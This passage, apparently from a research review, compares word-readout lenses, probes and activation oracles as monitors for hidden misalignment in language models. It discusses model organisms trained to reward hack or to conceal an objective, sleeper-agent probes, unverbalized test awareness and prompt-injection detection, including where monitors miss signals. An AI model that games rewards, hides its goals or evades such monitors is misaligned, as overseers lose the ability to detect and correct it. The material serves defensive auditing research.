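Model organisms allow a fairer test, because researchers know what is wrong with them and can compare them with a model that lacks the flaw. The first model organism in the J-lens paper learned to reward hack on coding tasks. The researchers tested a copy from each stage of its training, along with a baseline trained without the special documents or the reinforcement learning.

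| Version | Behaviour | Deception words in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No trained-in flaw | Essentially none |
| After fine-tuning on synthetic documents about coding reward hacks | Not yet trained to hack | Already substantial |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Hacks many tasks and misbehaves more broadly | Most |
| After safety training | Behaves well in chat-like tests but still misbehaves in agentic coding | Fewer than after the coding stage |

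The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. Twenty asked for a function for the user's own system, and the other twenty showed a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often *fake*, *trick*, *fraud*, *secretly*, *hidden* and their variants appeared in the top ten tokens at the start of the reply. The signal was strongest when they forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the activation at that token. For a request to write a function that checks credit card numbers, the baseline's readout contained *code*, *request* and *prompt*, while the readouts of the other three versions contained many deception words.

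This is much better evidence than a single transcript because it uses a fixed word list, many prompts and a baseline, but it does not show that the words represent an intention to cheat. They were already common after the model had read about reward hacking, before it learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning. The documents may have linked coding with *fake* and *trick* regardless of what the model intended. A useful comparison would be a model that read the same documents and then learned to code honestly.

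The J-lens showed no signal on non-coding prompts for any version of the model. The paper attributes this to the model's misalignment being specific to coding. That explanation fits the final version better than the version before safety training, which the paper describes as broadly misaligned. For that earlier version, the lack of signal outside coding would have been poor evidence that the model was safe.

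Nanda is not particularly impressed by this experiment and suspects that this kind of misalignment has a prominent direction in the activations that would be easy to detect anyway.

### A model with a hidden objective

The second model organism exploits supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, other researchers made it from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as one for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

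The J-lens paper tested this organism on three kinds of prompt: those unrelated to the preferences, such as "What is 17 times 23?", those related to one of them, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and those asking the model about itself. At the start of the reply, *reward* and *bias* consistently appeared in the top 25 J-lens tokens for all three kinds, most often on prompts related to a preference. Neither word appeared in a baseline without the hidden objective.

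The logit lens found neither word in the organism, even at the same positions. The activations were identical, so the difference came entirely from the decoder. An auditor using only the logit lens would have missed these two signs of the objective.

The researchers knew the objective, so they knew which words to count. An auditor without this knowledge would have had to notice *reward* and *bias* among more common tokens such as *assistant*, *chat* and *bot*, and then work out what they meant. Nanda still considers the result very impressive, because many researchers had taken a while to find this objective. According to the review, this kind of training may also keep a model constantly focused on one narrow subject, which would make the objective easier to read than in a normally trained model.

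Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder test, in which an AI agent had to discover the objective without being told what to look for. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the organism's training data, so most of their audits still failed. Agents without an autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

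The descriptions also depended on the layer. Those from an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models. Those from one trained two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned individual preferences. Some of the information may have come from the autoencoder's own weights instead of the activation, because the researchers built the autoencoder from copies of the organism, whose weights already contained information about the invented study.

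### Readouts as a source of hypotheses

Nanda's review recommends using the lens early in an investigation, when a model has done something strange and nobody knows why. A suspicious word would be some evidence, but the investigator should check it by other means. For example, if the lens showed signs of test awareness during an evaluation, Nanda would think it moderately more likely that the model was aware. Nanda does not expect the lens to flag everything important, and would not be surprised if it did not help in a particular investigation.

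In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with colleagues, describe the words found in the prompt-injection case as covert thoughts and see the audit results as clear signs of hidden deliberation. This is a stronger interpretation of the same readouts, but they offer no new evidence that the words played a part in the model's decisions.

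Finding suspicious words by eye takes time, so the J-lens paper tested whether an AI investigator could use the lens. The investigator assessed eighteen claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts and could request readouts at any position. It did about as well with the J-lens as with a natural language autoencoder on four of the transcripts, and slightly better with the J-lens overall.

The J-lens did much worse on the other two. In one, Claude gave a rewarded even number instead of the odd one the user wanted. The lens showed *reward*, *contestant* and *rejection*, which were too vague to establish what the model had concluded. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the autoencoder. In the other, Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, but the J-lens showed no specifically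 Russian tokens at that point.

The scoring favoured the autoencoder because the researchers took the answer key from earlier autoencoder findings. If those findings were wrong, an investigator using the J-lens could lose points for a correct answer. Nanda finds the answer key plausible but does not trust autoencoders enough to be sure of it.

In a forum reply to this doubt, Viswanath describes an experiment that inserted a chosen concept into a model's activations, so that the correct answer was known, and tested whether an autoencoder's output would identify it. It did, with no false positives in four kinds of control, including one with no inserted concept and others with random directions. Viswanath also combined the J-space part of one concept with the remaining part of another. The model's report included only the concept in J-space, while the autoencoder detected both. However, these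 activations were artificial, and Viswanath lists test awareness among the natural cases still to be tried.

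## Why a harmful word usually tells more than its absence

A monitor either raises an alarm or stays silent on each case, and both results are evidence about whether the case is harmful. For most word-readout monitors measured so far, the alarm is the stronger evidence because of their error rates. For a monitor with different error rates, silence can be the stronger evidence.

### The strength of an alarm and of silence

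A result is strong evidence of harm if it occurs much more often in harmful cases than in harmless ones. The ratio of the two frequencies is called the likelihood ratio. An alarm occurs in harmful cases at a rate equal to the sensitivity, s, and in harmless cases at a rate equal to the false-positive rate, f. Its likelihood ratio is therefore

s / f

Silence occurs in all the other cases, so its likelihood ratio is

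(1 − s) / (1 − f)

To update a probability, one converts it to odds, which are the chance that the case is harmful divided by the chance that it is harmless. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, roughly what Mosafer measured for plainly harmful prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 16, and silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 999. An alarm raises them to 16 to 999, a probability of about 1.6%. Silence lowers the probability to about 0.02%.

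If the monitor raises no alarm, the probability that the request is harmless rises only from 99.9% to 99.98%. An alarm makes harm almost sixteen times as likely as before, though still unlikely.

Researchers who study medical tests use the same ratios. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of rules for detecting shifts in time series, counts a ratio above 10 as strong evidence that a condition is present and a ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence against it. The alarm in the example meets this standard for strong evidence, but the absence of an alarm doesn't.

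*Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a brain disorder, notes that likelihood ratios are largely independent of how common the condition is. The same monitor could therefore be far more informative in an audit where one transcript in ten is harmful. An alarm would raise the probability of harm from 10% to 64%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to 2.3%. These figures hold only if the harmful transcripts resemble the cases used to measure the monitor's sensitivity.

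### When silence is stronger

An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by s/f, and silence divides them by (1 − f)/(1 − s). The alarm is the stronger evidence when the first number is larger, which is the case when

s(1 − s) > f(1 − f)

The difference between the two sides equals (s − f)(1 − s − f). Since s is larger than f for any monitor that works better than chance, the difference is positive when 1 − s is larger than f. An alarm is therefore stronger evidence than its absence if the share of harmful cases the monitor misses is larger than the share of harmless cases it flags.

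| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | An alarm multiplies the odds by | Silence divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 4.75 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 19 |
| 99% | 5% | 19.8 | 95 |

Better sensitivity mainly makes the absence of a harmful word more informative. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 99% makes that absence twenty times stronger as evidence, but makes the presence of a harmful word only slightly stronger.

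For some existing monitors, the absence of an alarm may already shift the odds of harm more than an alarm does. The probe that Zhang and colleagues applied to inserted template tokens stopped at least 99.7% of harmful answers on Gemma 2 9B and flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Taken at face value, these rates mean that an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by about 250 and its absence divides them by about 330.

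Doctors have a mnemonic for this, SNOUT, which means that a negative result on a sensitive test rules the disease out. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019) point out in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* that sensitivity is the chance of a positive result in someone who has the disease, whereas a doctor needs to know the chance that someone with a given result has it.

An alarm also tends to be stronger evidence than its absence because operators need to keep false alarms rare, and the stricter threshold this requires usually lowers sensitivity. Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. An alarm then multiplies the odds by 2,000, while the absence of an alarm only divides them by 1.25.

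### Sensitivity to unknown threats

A developer can measure the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, which is plentiful and almost entirely harmless. To measure sensitivity, the developer needs examples of the harm, and nobody has any for kinds of deception that no model has been caught in.

Even for known threats, a small sample leaves the meaning of silence much less certain than the meaning of an alarm. Mosafer's 80% sensitivity appears to come from 12 of 15 prompts, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio would be between 11 and 19 for an alarm and between 0.07 and 0.48 for silence. Silence could therefore be anything from strong to weak evidence against a threat.

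A larger problem is that the signal may be missing altogether. Let p be the probability that the harmful cases of interest leave no trace in the readout, so that they trigger the alarm only as often as harmless cases do. The ratio for silence becomes

p + (1 − p) × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

If p is 50%, the ratio for silence in the original example rises from 0.21 to about 0.61, so silence lowers the probability of harm only from 0.1% to 0.06%. The ratio for an alarm falls from 16 to 8.5, so an alarm is still fairly strong evidence of harm.

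The ratio for silence can never be lower than p, however good the monitor was in testing. To reach the medical threshold of 0.1, a developer would have to be at least 90% sure that the signal is still there. Even with a very sensitive monitor, less doubt than that can make silence weaker evidence than an alarm. With a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 5%, silence is stronger evidence only while p is below about 4%.

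Collecting more readings without a harmful word does not remove this limit. If each of a hundred conversations gave independent evidence, finding no harmful word in any of them would almost rule out harm. But if the model's harmful plans never show up in the readout, all hundred readings miss them for the same reason. With p at 50%, the combined ratio cannot fall below 0.5.

The signal could realistically be missing. In the JADR tests, safety words barely distinguished forbidden requests from harmless ones in the model with its refusal direction removed, so the absence of these words there would have a ratio close to 1. Prosvirnin and colleagues treat passing their protocol as permission to go on to behavioural tests, not as a safety certification.

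The false-positive rate can also be wrong. If *illegal* ranks highly in 40% of a legal-advice service's harmless conversations, an alarm there has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5, whatever the rate on general traffic. But a developer can discover this by sampling the service's conversations. An alarm also gives an investigator a word, a layer and a position to examine, which the absence of an alarm does not.

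### What a harmful word leaves open

If *poison* ranks highly in the readout while a model is answering a question, the model may have recognized a dangerous request, it may be representing a word from a passage it is quoting, or it may be planning to explain how to poison someone. The readout could look the same in all three cases.

A likelihood ratio concerns a particular hypothesis, so an alarm can support one explanation without supporting another. Suppose refusal words appear in 95% of the dangerous requests that a model refuses, 60% of those it answers, and 5% of harmless requests. A refusal word is then strong evidence that the request is dangerous. But among dangerous requests, the likelihood ratio for the model answering is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so the same word makes a harmful answer less likely. These numbers are invented, but jailbreaks that weaken refusal signals would produce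 this pattern.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that training a base model to be an assistant causes safety concerns to appear in the readouts while the model is still reading the user's message. A danger word at that stage may be the assistant's reaction to the message. The paper also reports that *damn* appeared in the readout when a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. Telling a model to avoid a subject may therefore be one way to get words about that subject into its readout.

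Words that seem to show willingness are also hard to interpret. Gemma 2 9B refused almost all of the forbidden requests in the JADR tests, yet compliance words such as *guide* were more common for those requests than for harmless ones (AUC 0.662). Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute this to polite refusals, which often redirect the user to something else. In Qwen3-8B, which refused less often, compliance words were more common for harmless requests (AUC 0.242). A monitor that treated these words as a sign of intent would have wrongly ranked Gemma as the more willing of the two to comply with forbidden requests.

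### Harmful goals behind safe refusals

DangerLens tries to separate words for recognizing a danger from words for carrying it out. It also tests whether two models that refuse equally reliably can have different readouts.

Yang and colleagues took Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and trained one copy of each on safe responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained a second copy on harmful responses to the same prompts, then gave it the same safety training as the first. They repeated the procedure three times for each size. Afterwards, both kinds of copy complied on average with fewer than 0.5% of 320 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, so someone testing only their answers could not have told them apart.

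The researchers then gave each copy 800 other harmful prompts and applied the J-lens during its replies. A language-model judge decided whether each of the top 20 tokens named a concrete harm relevant to the prompt. In a separate pass, the judge assigned the relevant tokens to one of six roles:

- a harmful goal or consequence
- a method or means of causing harm
- recognition of a danger
- a safety measure, such as refusing
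- a harmless alternative or analysis
- irrelevant or unclear

The main score is the average number of words for concrete harmful goals and means in a list of 20 tokens. It leaves out words for recognition and refusal, which made up most of the signal in JADR.

Averaged over the eight types of danger, copies with a harmful history scored higher at all three model sizes, by about 0.07 harmful words per list in the smallest and largest models and 0.11 in the middle one. A difference of 0.1 means one extra harmful word in every ten lists. The difference was close to zero in the first layer and reached 0.255 near the midpoint of the 4-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, however, the copies with a harmful history scored lower on cyberattacks and on hate and harassment.

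The hidden difference did have some relation to later behaviour. When the researchers then trained all the copies on 200 of the harmful examples, those with a harmful history complied with more harmful requests than the others. The copies with a harmful history had already seen these examples before their safety training, so they may partly have been relearning them. At 4 billion parameters, they complied with 44.8% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 32.9% for the other copies. The gap was 6.9 percentage points for the smallest model and 4.0 for the largest. With 800 examples, the gap disappeared at 4 billion parameters but not at the other sizes.

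One of the 4-billion-parameter copies refused a request about deceiving people while *phishing* was in its readout, and after the 200 harmful examples it used that word in a harmful answer to the same prompt. But the researchers chose this and similar cases after seeing both the readouts and the later answers, and the words were often rare in the readouts. *Phishing* appeared in 5 of the 72 lists for its prompt, and *credentials*, from another case, appeared in only one.

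The main human rater rated 700 pairs of prompts and tokens, and agreed with the automatic judge on 107 of 110 explicit hazard words (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 99.1%). A second rater scored 100 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 94%, under a rule that allowed some difference between scores. The raters were instructed to assess the word itself and not to read a harmful meaning into it from the prompt, so their ratings support the claim that *phishing* names a concrete harm. They did not check the roles, which came only from the automatic judge.

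DangerLens separates kinds of words, but even a correct role does not show what the model is doing with a word. The judge never saw the model's answer, and within a training run it gave a word the same role for a given prompt whichever copy the word came from. If the prompt asks for help with a scam, *phishing* would be labeled a means of carrying it out, whether the model was considering that method or recognizing the danger in a request it was about to refuse.

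The paired design gives stronger evidence than any single word does. The two copies received the same prompts and final safety training, so a difference in their average counts points to their different histories. The result is less encouraging for a runtime alarm, because the copies almost never complied at this stage, so nearly every alarm for a harmful goal or means would have come before or during a safe reply.

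### Missing a behaviour on neutral prompts

When a monitor detects no harmful word, the harmful content may be absent from the activation, present in a form the decoder cannot show, or decoded into a word that is missing from the monitor's list. A positive control can help separate these explanations. The researcher applies the same decoder to a case where the content should be present and checks whether the expected words appear.

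In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) ran such a test on three versions of Qwen3-14B, each of which had learned a narrow task and then developed a broader fault.

| Model | Training task | Broader fault |
|---|---|---|
| German cities | Name former German cities in response to numbers | Brings up German nationalism and Nazi-era history |
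| Malicious fish | Put poisonous ingredients in fish recipes, but keep other recipes safe | Gives harmful advice when a prompt mentions the sea |
| Obvious lies | Answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods | Gives false answers to other questions under certain system prompts |

The researchers gave each model ordinary prompts unrelated to its task. They averaged its activations at the last prompt token and subtracted the same model's average from before fine-tuning. They decoded the difference with the logit lens and counted how many of the top 100 tokens matched a list of words for that model's behaviour.

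At layer 32 of 40, the German-cities model had 12 matches, including *Germany* and *Deutschland*. The fish model and the lying model had none. The fish model's top tokens included *Here* and *Sure*, and the lying model's included *Certainly* and *Interesting*.

For the positive control, the researchers decoded the corresponding difference on prompts from the fish model's own training task, and 10 of the top 100 tokens matched the list of words for poison and fish. The lens could detect this content when it was present, which suggests that the content was missing on neutral prompts. The lying model's zero is harder to interpret unless the lens also finds words for falsehood while that model is lying, because a model could give wrong answers without representing anything that decodes to *false* or *lie*.

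Kutsyk and Zieliński also checked the result without a lens. They added each model's neutral-prompt difference back into its activations while asking it about its own behaviour. As a result, the share of questions on which the German-cities model described its fault rose by 25 percentage points, but the share did not rise for the fish model or the lying model. The test used only 12 questions, but its result is consistent with the readouts.

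The fish model produced no harmful decoded words on neutral prompts because its activations contained no sign of the fault there. An auditor who used only those prompts would have found nothing wrong with a model that puts poison in recipes. The positive control worked because the researchers already knew to ask about fish, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault does not know which prompts would bring it out. A runtime monitor at least reads the conversations where the fault occurs.

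The German-cities result also shows how little a successful readout can reveal. Several of the matches, such as *GmbH* (a type of German company) and *Entwicklung* (development), indicate only the German language or Germany in general. An auditor could infer from them that the model had some connection with Germany, but not that it would start praising the German Empire. Detection was also easier than in ordinary monitoring, because the method averaged over many prompts and compared the model with its earlier version.

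### Activation oracles with blind spots

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They extend the LatentQA approach with a wider mix of training tasks. An auditor can ask an oracle directly whether a model is hiding something, so an answer that mentions nothing suspicious might seem more informative than a list of decoded tokens with no harmful words.

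Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested this with 20 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B. Each copy had learned to keep a secret word, such as *leaf* or *moon*. Some gave hints about the word and others refused to discuss it. They trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the fine-tuned copies. They expected an oracle trained on a model with a particular secret to specialize in finding it.

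The opposite happened. The table shows how often the oracles named the secret word when reading copies that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the secret-word task.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Models with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Models with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

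The blind spot was specific to the word. When the researchers trained a model with both *leaf* and *moon* as secrets, the oracles trained on *leaf* gave *moon* a much higher probability than *leaf*, and those trained on *moon* did the reverse. On copies that refused to discuss their secret, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another.

The secret word was clearly in the activations, because the oracle trained on the original model could usually name it. It also seems to have reached the oracles that failed, since probes on their late layers identified it far more often than the one-in-five chance rate. The probability of the correct word recovered the most when the researchers removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23. One plausible explanation is that the secret was present in all the training activations, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore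 it.

The probe results need some caution because the experiment covers only five words and one base model. The researchers also warn that, in a related test on the secret-keeping models themselves, a probe may have recognized which fine-tuned copy an activation came from rather than the word.

A lens cannot learn to ignore a word in this way, since nobody trains it to answer questions. But the model used to fit the lens still matters. Yang and colleagues repeated part of their DangerLens comparison with different lenses, using one training run per model size. The table shows how many more harmful goals and means they found per list in the copies with a harmful history.

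| Lens | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens fitted separately to each copy | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| J-lens fitted to the original model | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

With the logit lens, the researchers would have found no harmful trace in the history of the smallest model. For the two larger models, a lens fitted before any of this training showed a difference more than twice as large as lenses fitted afterwards did. Safety training may weaken the route from harmful concepts to the output, and a lens fitted afterwards would include that change. Whatever the cause, an auditor with access to the earlier model should try a lens fitted before the fine-tuning as well as a new one.

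Decoders that write sentences raise a further problem because they rarely return nothing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's answers don't indicate how certain they are. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists made-up claims and vagueness among the main faults of current oracles. The improved training it describes made the oracles more convenient to use but only slightly more capable.

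A harmful word tells more than its absence only if false positives are rare, so a method that makes up findings can remove this advantage. Kutsyk and Zieliński measured the problem in introspection adapters, small add-ons that make a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour. For two of the seven hidden behaviours they tested, at least 99% of the adapter's responses confidently described the wrong one. Their own method, which trains a separate adapter for each model, reduced the share of made-up behaviours across all their tests from 59% to 29%. They also tried the introspection adapter on a control model with no hidden behaviour, and most of its wrong answers described behaviours that the model did not have.

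## Word readouts compared with trained probes

A developer who can collect examples of a harm can train a probe on them instead of choosing words. The two methods do almost the same arithmetic and differ mainly in how the developer gets the direction to look for.

### A word readout is a linear probe

A linear probe gives an activation h the score p · h + b, where p is a direction learned from labelled examples and b is a constant. For the lens, let u be the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to a particular word. Leaving out normalization, the word's J-lens score at layer k is

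score = u · (Jₖhₖ)

score = (Jₖᵀu) · hₖ

In the second line, the matrix multiplies the word's row instead of the activation (ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns). The term in brackets is now the word's J-lens vector, a fixed direction that doesn't depend on the activation. A word readout is therefore a linear probe with p = Jₖᵀu and b = 0. Its direction is not fitted to examples of harm. For the logit lens, the direction is u.

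Normalization multiplies each entry by a fixed factor, which we can include in u. It also divides the vector by a single number, which affects only comparisons of raw scores between activations.

Adding up the raw scores of fifty words gives another linear probe, whose direction is the sum of the fifty words' directions. JADR instead counts how many listed words reach the top 100, which is not linear because a word's rank depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

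If there is no limit on how many J-lens vectors can be combined, and their weights can be positive or negative, a combination can typically reproduce any probe's direction, just as it can reproduce any activation. A trained probe can therefore use many directions that a short word list can't, but its direction may not correspond to any recognizable words. *JailbreakLens* found that its most accurate type of probe decoded mainly to fragments. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) decoded safety probes from four models in the same way, listing each probe's top 20 tokens to see what it had learned.

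### What each method needs

A word-readout alarm needs a fitted lens, a word list and some harmless traffic for setting the threshold. The developer needs harmful examples only to measure how much the alarm catches. Training a probe normally requires harmful examples, and for some kinds of misbehaviour few or none exist.

Generic examples are sometimes enough to train a probe. Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to pursue a dangerous hidden goal when a trigger appeared. It trained the probes on pairs of dialogues, such as one where the assistant answers yes when asked if it is doing something dangerous and one where it answers no. The dialogues contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, yet the probes predicted when the models would act on the hidden goal with an AUC above 0.99. A goal that researchers train in deliberately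 may be easier to detect than one that develops by itself.

Probes need very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. A forward pass through a model of that size takes roughly 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the computation. Scoring fifty words at every layer would take fifty times as much as the probe, which is still negligible. The paper tested probes on requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with thresholds that blocked 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Against a fixed collection of jailbreaks, the probes did about as well as separate language models fine-tuned as classifiers.

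The main advantage of a readout over a probe is that it can reveal a problem nobody was looking for. A probe gives a single number for the property it was trained on. An investigator who had never considered prompt injection could still have noticed *injection* in the readouts of Claude Opus 4.5.

However, a probe can recognize a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect prompt injections in material that an AI agent retrieves, such as an email. The probes read the activation just before the agent began its reply. The researchers trained them on eight combinations of task environment, attack and agent instructions, then tested them on sixteen combinations in which all three were new. The AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979 across eight open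 models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers used the test results to pick each model's best layer.

### Detecting information the model does not use

Training adjusts a probe to separate two sets of examples by whatever differences help, whether or not the model uses those differences.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, a model trained mostly on Italian and English, with falsehoods about 25 facts, each phrased in five ways. In 25 cases the model went along with the falsehood although the J-lens showed the true answer among its top ten tokens. The researchers then removed various directions from the activations to see whether the model would correct itself.

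Removing the J-lens direction for the false word restored the right answer in 11 of the 25 cases. A probe trained to distinguish false premises from true ones was 77% accurate at its best layer. Removing the probe's direction restored no right answers and changed the output in only three cases, about the same as removing the direction for an unrelated word.

This is weaker evidence against probes than it looks. Removing the direction for a false word makes the model more likely to write something else, but there is no reason to expect that removing a sign that the premise is false would make the model correct it. The researchers also removed the probe's direction only in layers 19 to 29, although the probe was most accurate at layer 10. The result does show that a direction can carry information about a falsehood without causing the falsehood to stay in the answer.

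Information that a model fails to act on can be especially useful to a monitor. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite hidden attacks repeatedly until they succeeded. Probes trained without these attacks detected them with AUCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma 4 31B, even though the agents had obeyed the attacker. When the probe's score was high, the researchers inserted a short warning about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B.

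A more serious problem is that a probe can learn the topic or style of its training examples instead of the harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested one probe on an early layer and another on a middle layer. The early-layer probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests within one benchmark with an AUC of only 0.643, but distinguished two collections of harmless text with an AUC of 0.866. The middle-layer probe detected harm much better, with an AUC of 0.933, but still distinguished the two harmless collections with an AUC of 0.792. With its threshold calibrated on harmless text, it flagged 1.8% of that text and 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests.

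Larger and more varied training sets reduce this risk. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, probes trained on few examples soon classified those examples well but did worse on new kinds of attack, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. With 256 examples, the probe on Qwen3-8B reached an AUC of 0.909 on the hardest test.

That probe also worked on transcripts from other models, which the researchers fed through Qwen3-8B, and did about as well as probes trained on those models' own activations. This suggests that it mostly detects something in the text that any capable model would represent, rather than a reaction internal to the agent under attack. It is still useful for detecting prompt injection, but the same approach might not work for a plan that never appears in the text.

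### Direct comparisons

Few studies compare a lens and a probe on the same data. Their results conflict, and each has a flaw that could favour one method.

For plain harmful requests, Mosafer compared the JADR-style safety score with linear probes on ten small models. The table gives AUCs for five of them, using the best probe for each model.

| Model | J-lens word score | Logit-lens word score | Linear probe |
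|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, safety-trained | 0.659 | 0.488 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, safety-trained | 0.455 | 0.478 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety-trained | 0.611 | 0.688 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B, base model | 0.772 | 0.560 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-4B, safety-trained | 0.940 | 0.889 | 1.000 |

The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on every model, including base models with no safety training. But the harmful prompts came from StrongREJECT and the harmless ones from XSTest, so a probe could have learned to tell the two collections apart by style. This was less likely to affect the word score, which was not fitted to the prompts, so the probes' real advantage is probably smaller than the measured one. The measured advantage was also considerably smaller in the largest safety-trained model.

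**A learned classifier on lens features.** Mosafer also combined the two methods by training a logistic regression on the counts of safety and harm words at every layer. The regression learns a weight for each count. The table compares the share of plain harmful prompts it caught with the share caught by the ordinary word-count alarm at the last prompt token. Both had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

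| Model | Word-count alarm | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80% | 53% |
| SmolLM2-135M, trained to refuse | 20% | 0% |

Learning the weights seems to have made the alarm worse, but the two false-positive rates differed in practice. The classifier flagged at most 0.4% of the held-out harmless prompts, so its threshold was much stricter than intended, and a lower one might have caught more. The paper also describes the classifier as fitted on features from adversarial attacks, whose readouts contained few safety words, so it could be poor at detecting plain requests.

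The samples were also very small. The experiment appears to have used the same fifteen prompts per model as Mosafer's comparison of positions, which would make the counts 5 against 2, 12 against 8 and 3 against 0. None of these differences would be statistically significant on its own, though all three are in the same direction. No model had more than 1.5 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the two alarms would compare on a large commercial model. It also did not test deliberate evasion, where the learned classifier did better.

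*TriLens* (2026) had more success using a learned classifier on lens features to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The classifier's inputs were entropies rather than words. These entropies measure how widely the logit lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary at each layer. Even a linear version beat an existing activation probe in all twelve comparisons, although it had three times as many inputs as the probe. A lens may therefore provide useful information even when none of its top words is on a monitor's word list.

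Davide and Collovà also compared how often each method detected that Minerva still represented the truth when it gave a wrong answer. Across 29 errors, the J-lens found the true answer in 25 cases and the logit lens in 21. The probe detected the false premise in 14 cases when it used the same layers as the lenses, and in 18 at its best layer. It also falsely flagged four or five of the 20 prompts with true premises, depending on the layer.

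The tasks were not equally hard, because the researchers specified which word to look for in the lens readout, while the probe had to classify a premise about facts that were not in its training data. The study does not report a false-positive rate for the lenses. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens showed several painters, so the right name could appear simply as one of several plausible candidates.

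Probes may have an advantage in early layers because they can adapt to each layer's coordinates. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compared a linear probe with the logit lens on analogy questions in Gemma 2 9B. The probability of the correct answer typically began to rise in earlier layers with the probe than with the logit lens.

**Unspoken test awareness.** *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison closest to a real auditing problem. Researchers can't check whether a detector of test awareness is right unless they know whether the model has recognized a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognized one, then trained it not to discuss tests in its reasoning. The sign responded to what the model was told. It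 appeared in fewer than 1% of replies on every set of prompts they tried when the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations before it appeared. They built all their detectors on the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC for the best detector of each type, which read the activation just before the model began to reason.

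| Prompts | Linear probe | J-lens word score | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench, test-awareness prompts | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers, test-awareness prompts | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The J-lens had the highest median, but no method was reliable, and all three were near chance on Triggers. The lens's figures also had more room to benefit from luck, since they are for the best of 22 scores and the probe's are for the best of ten. The BBH results mean little because the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

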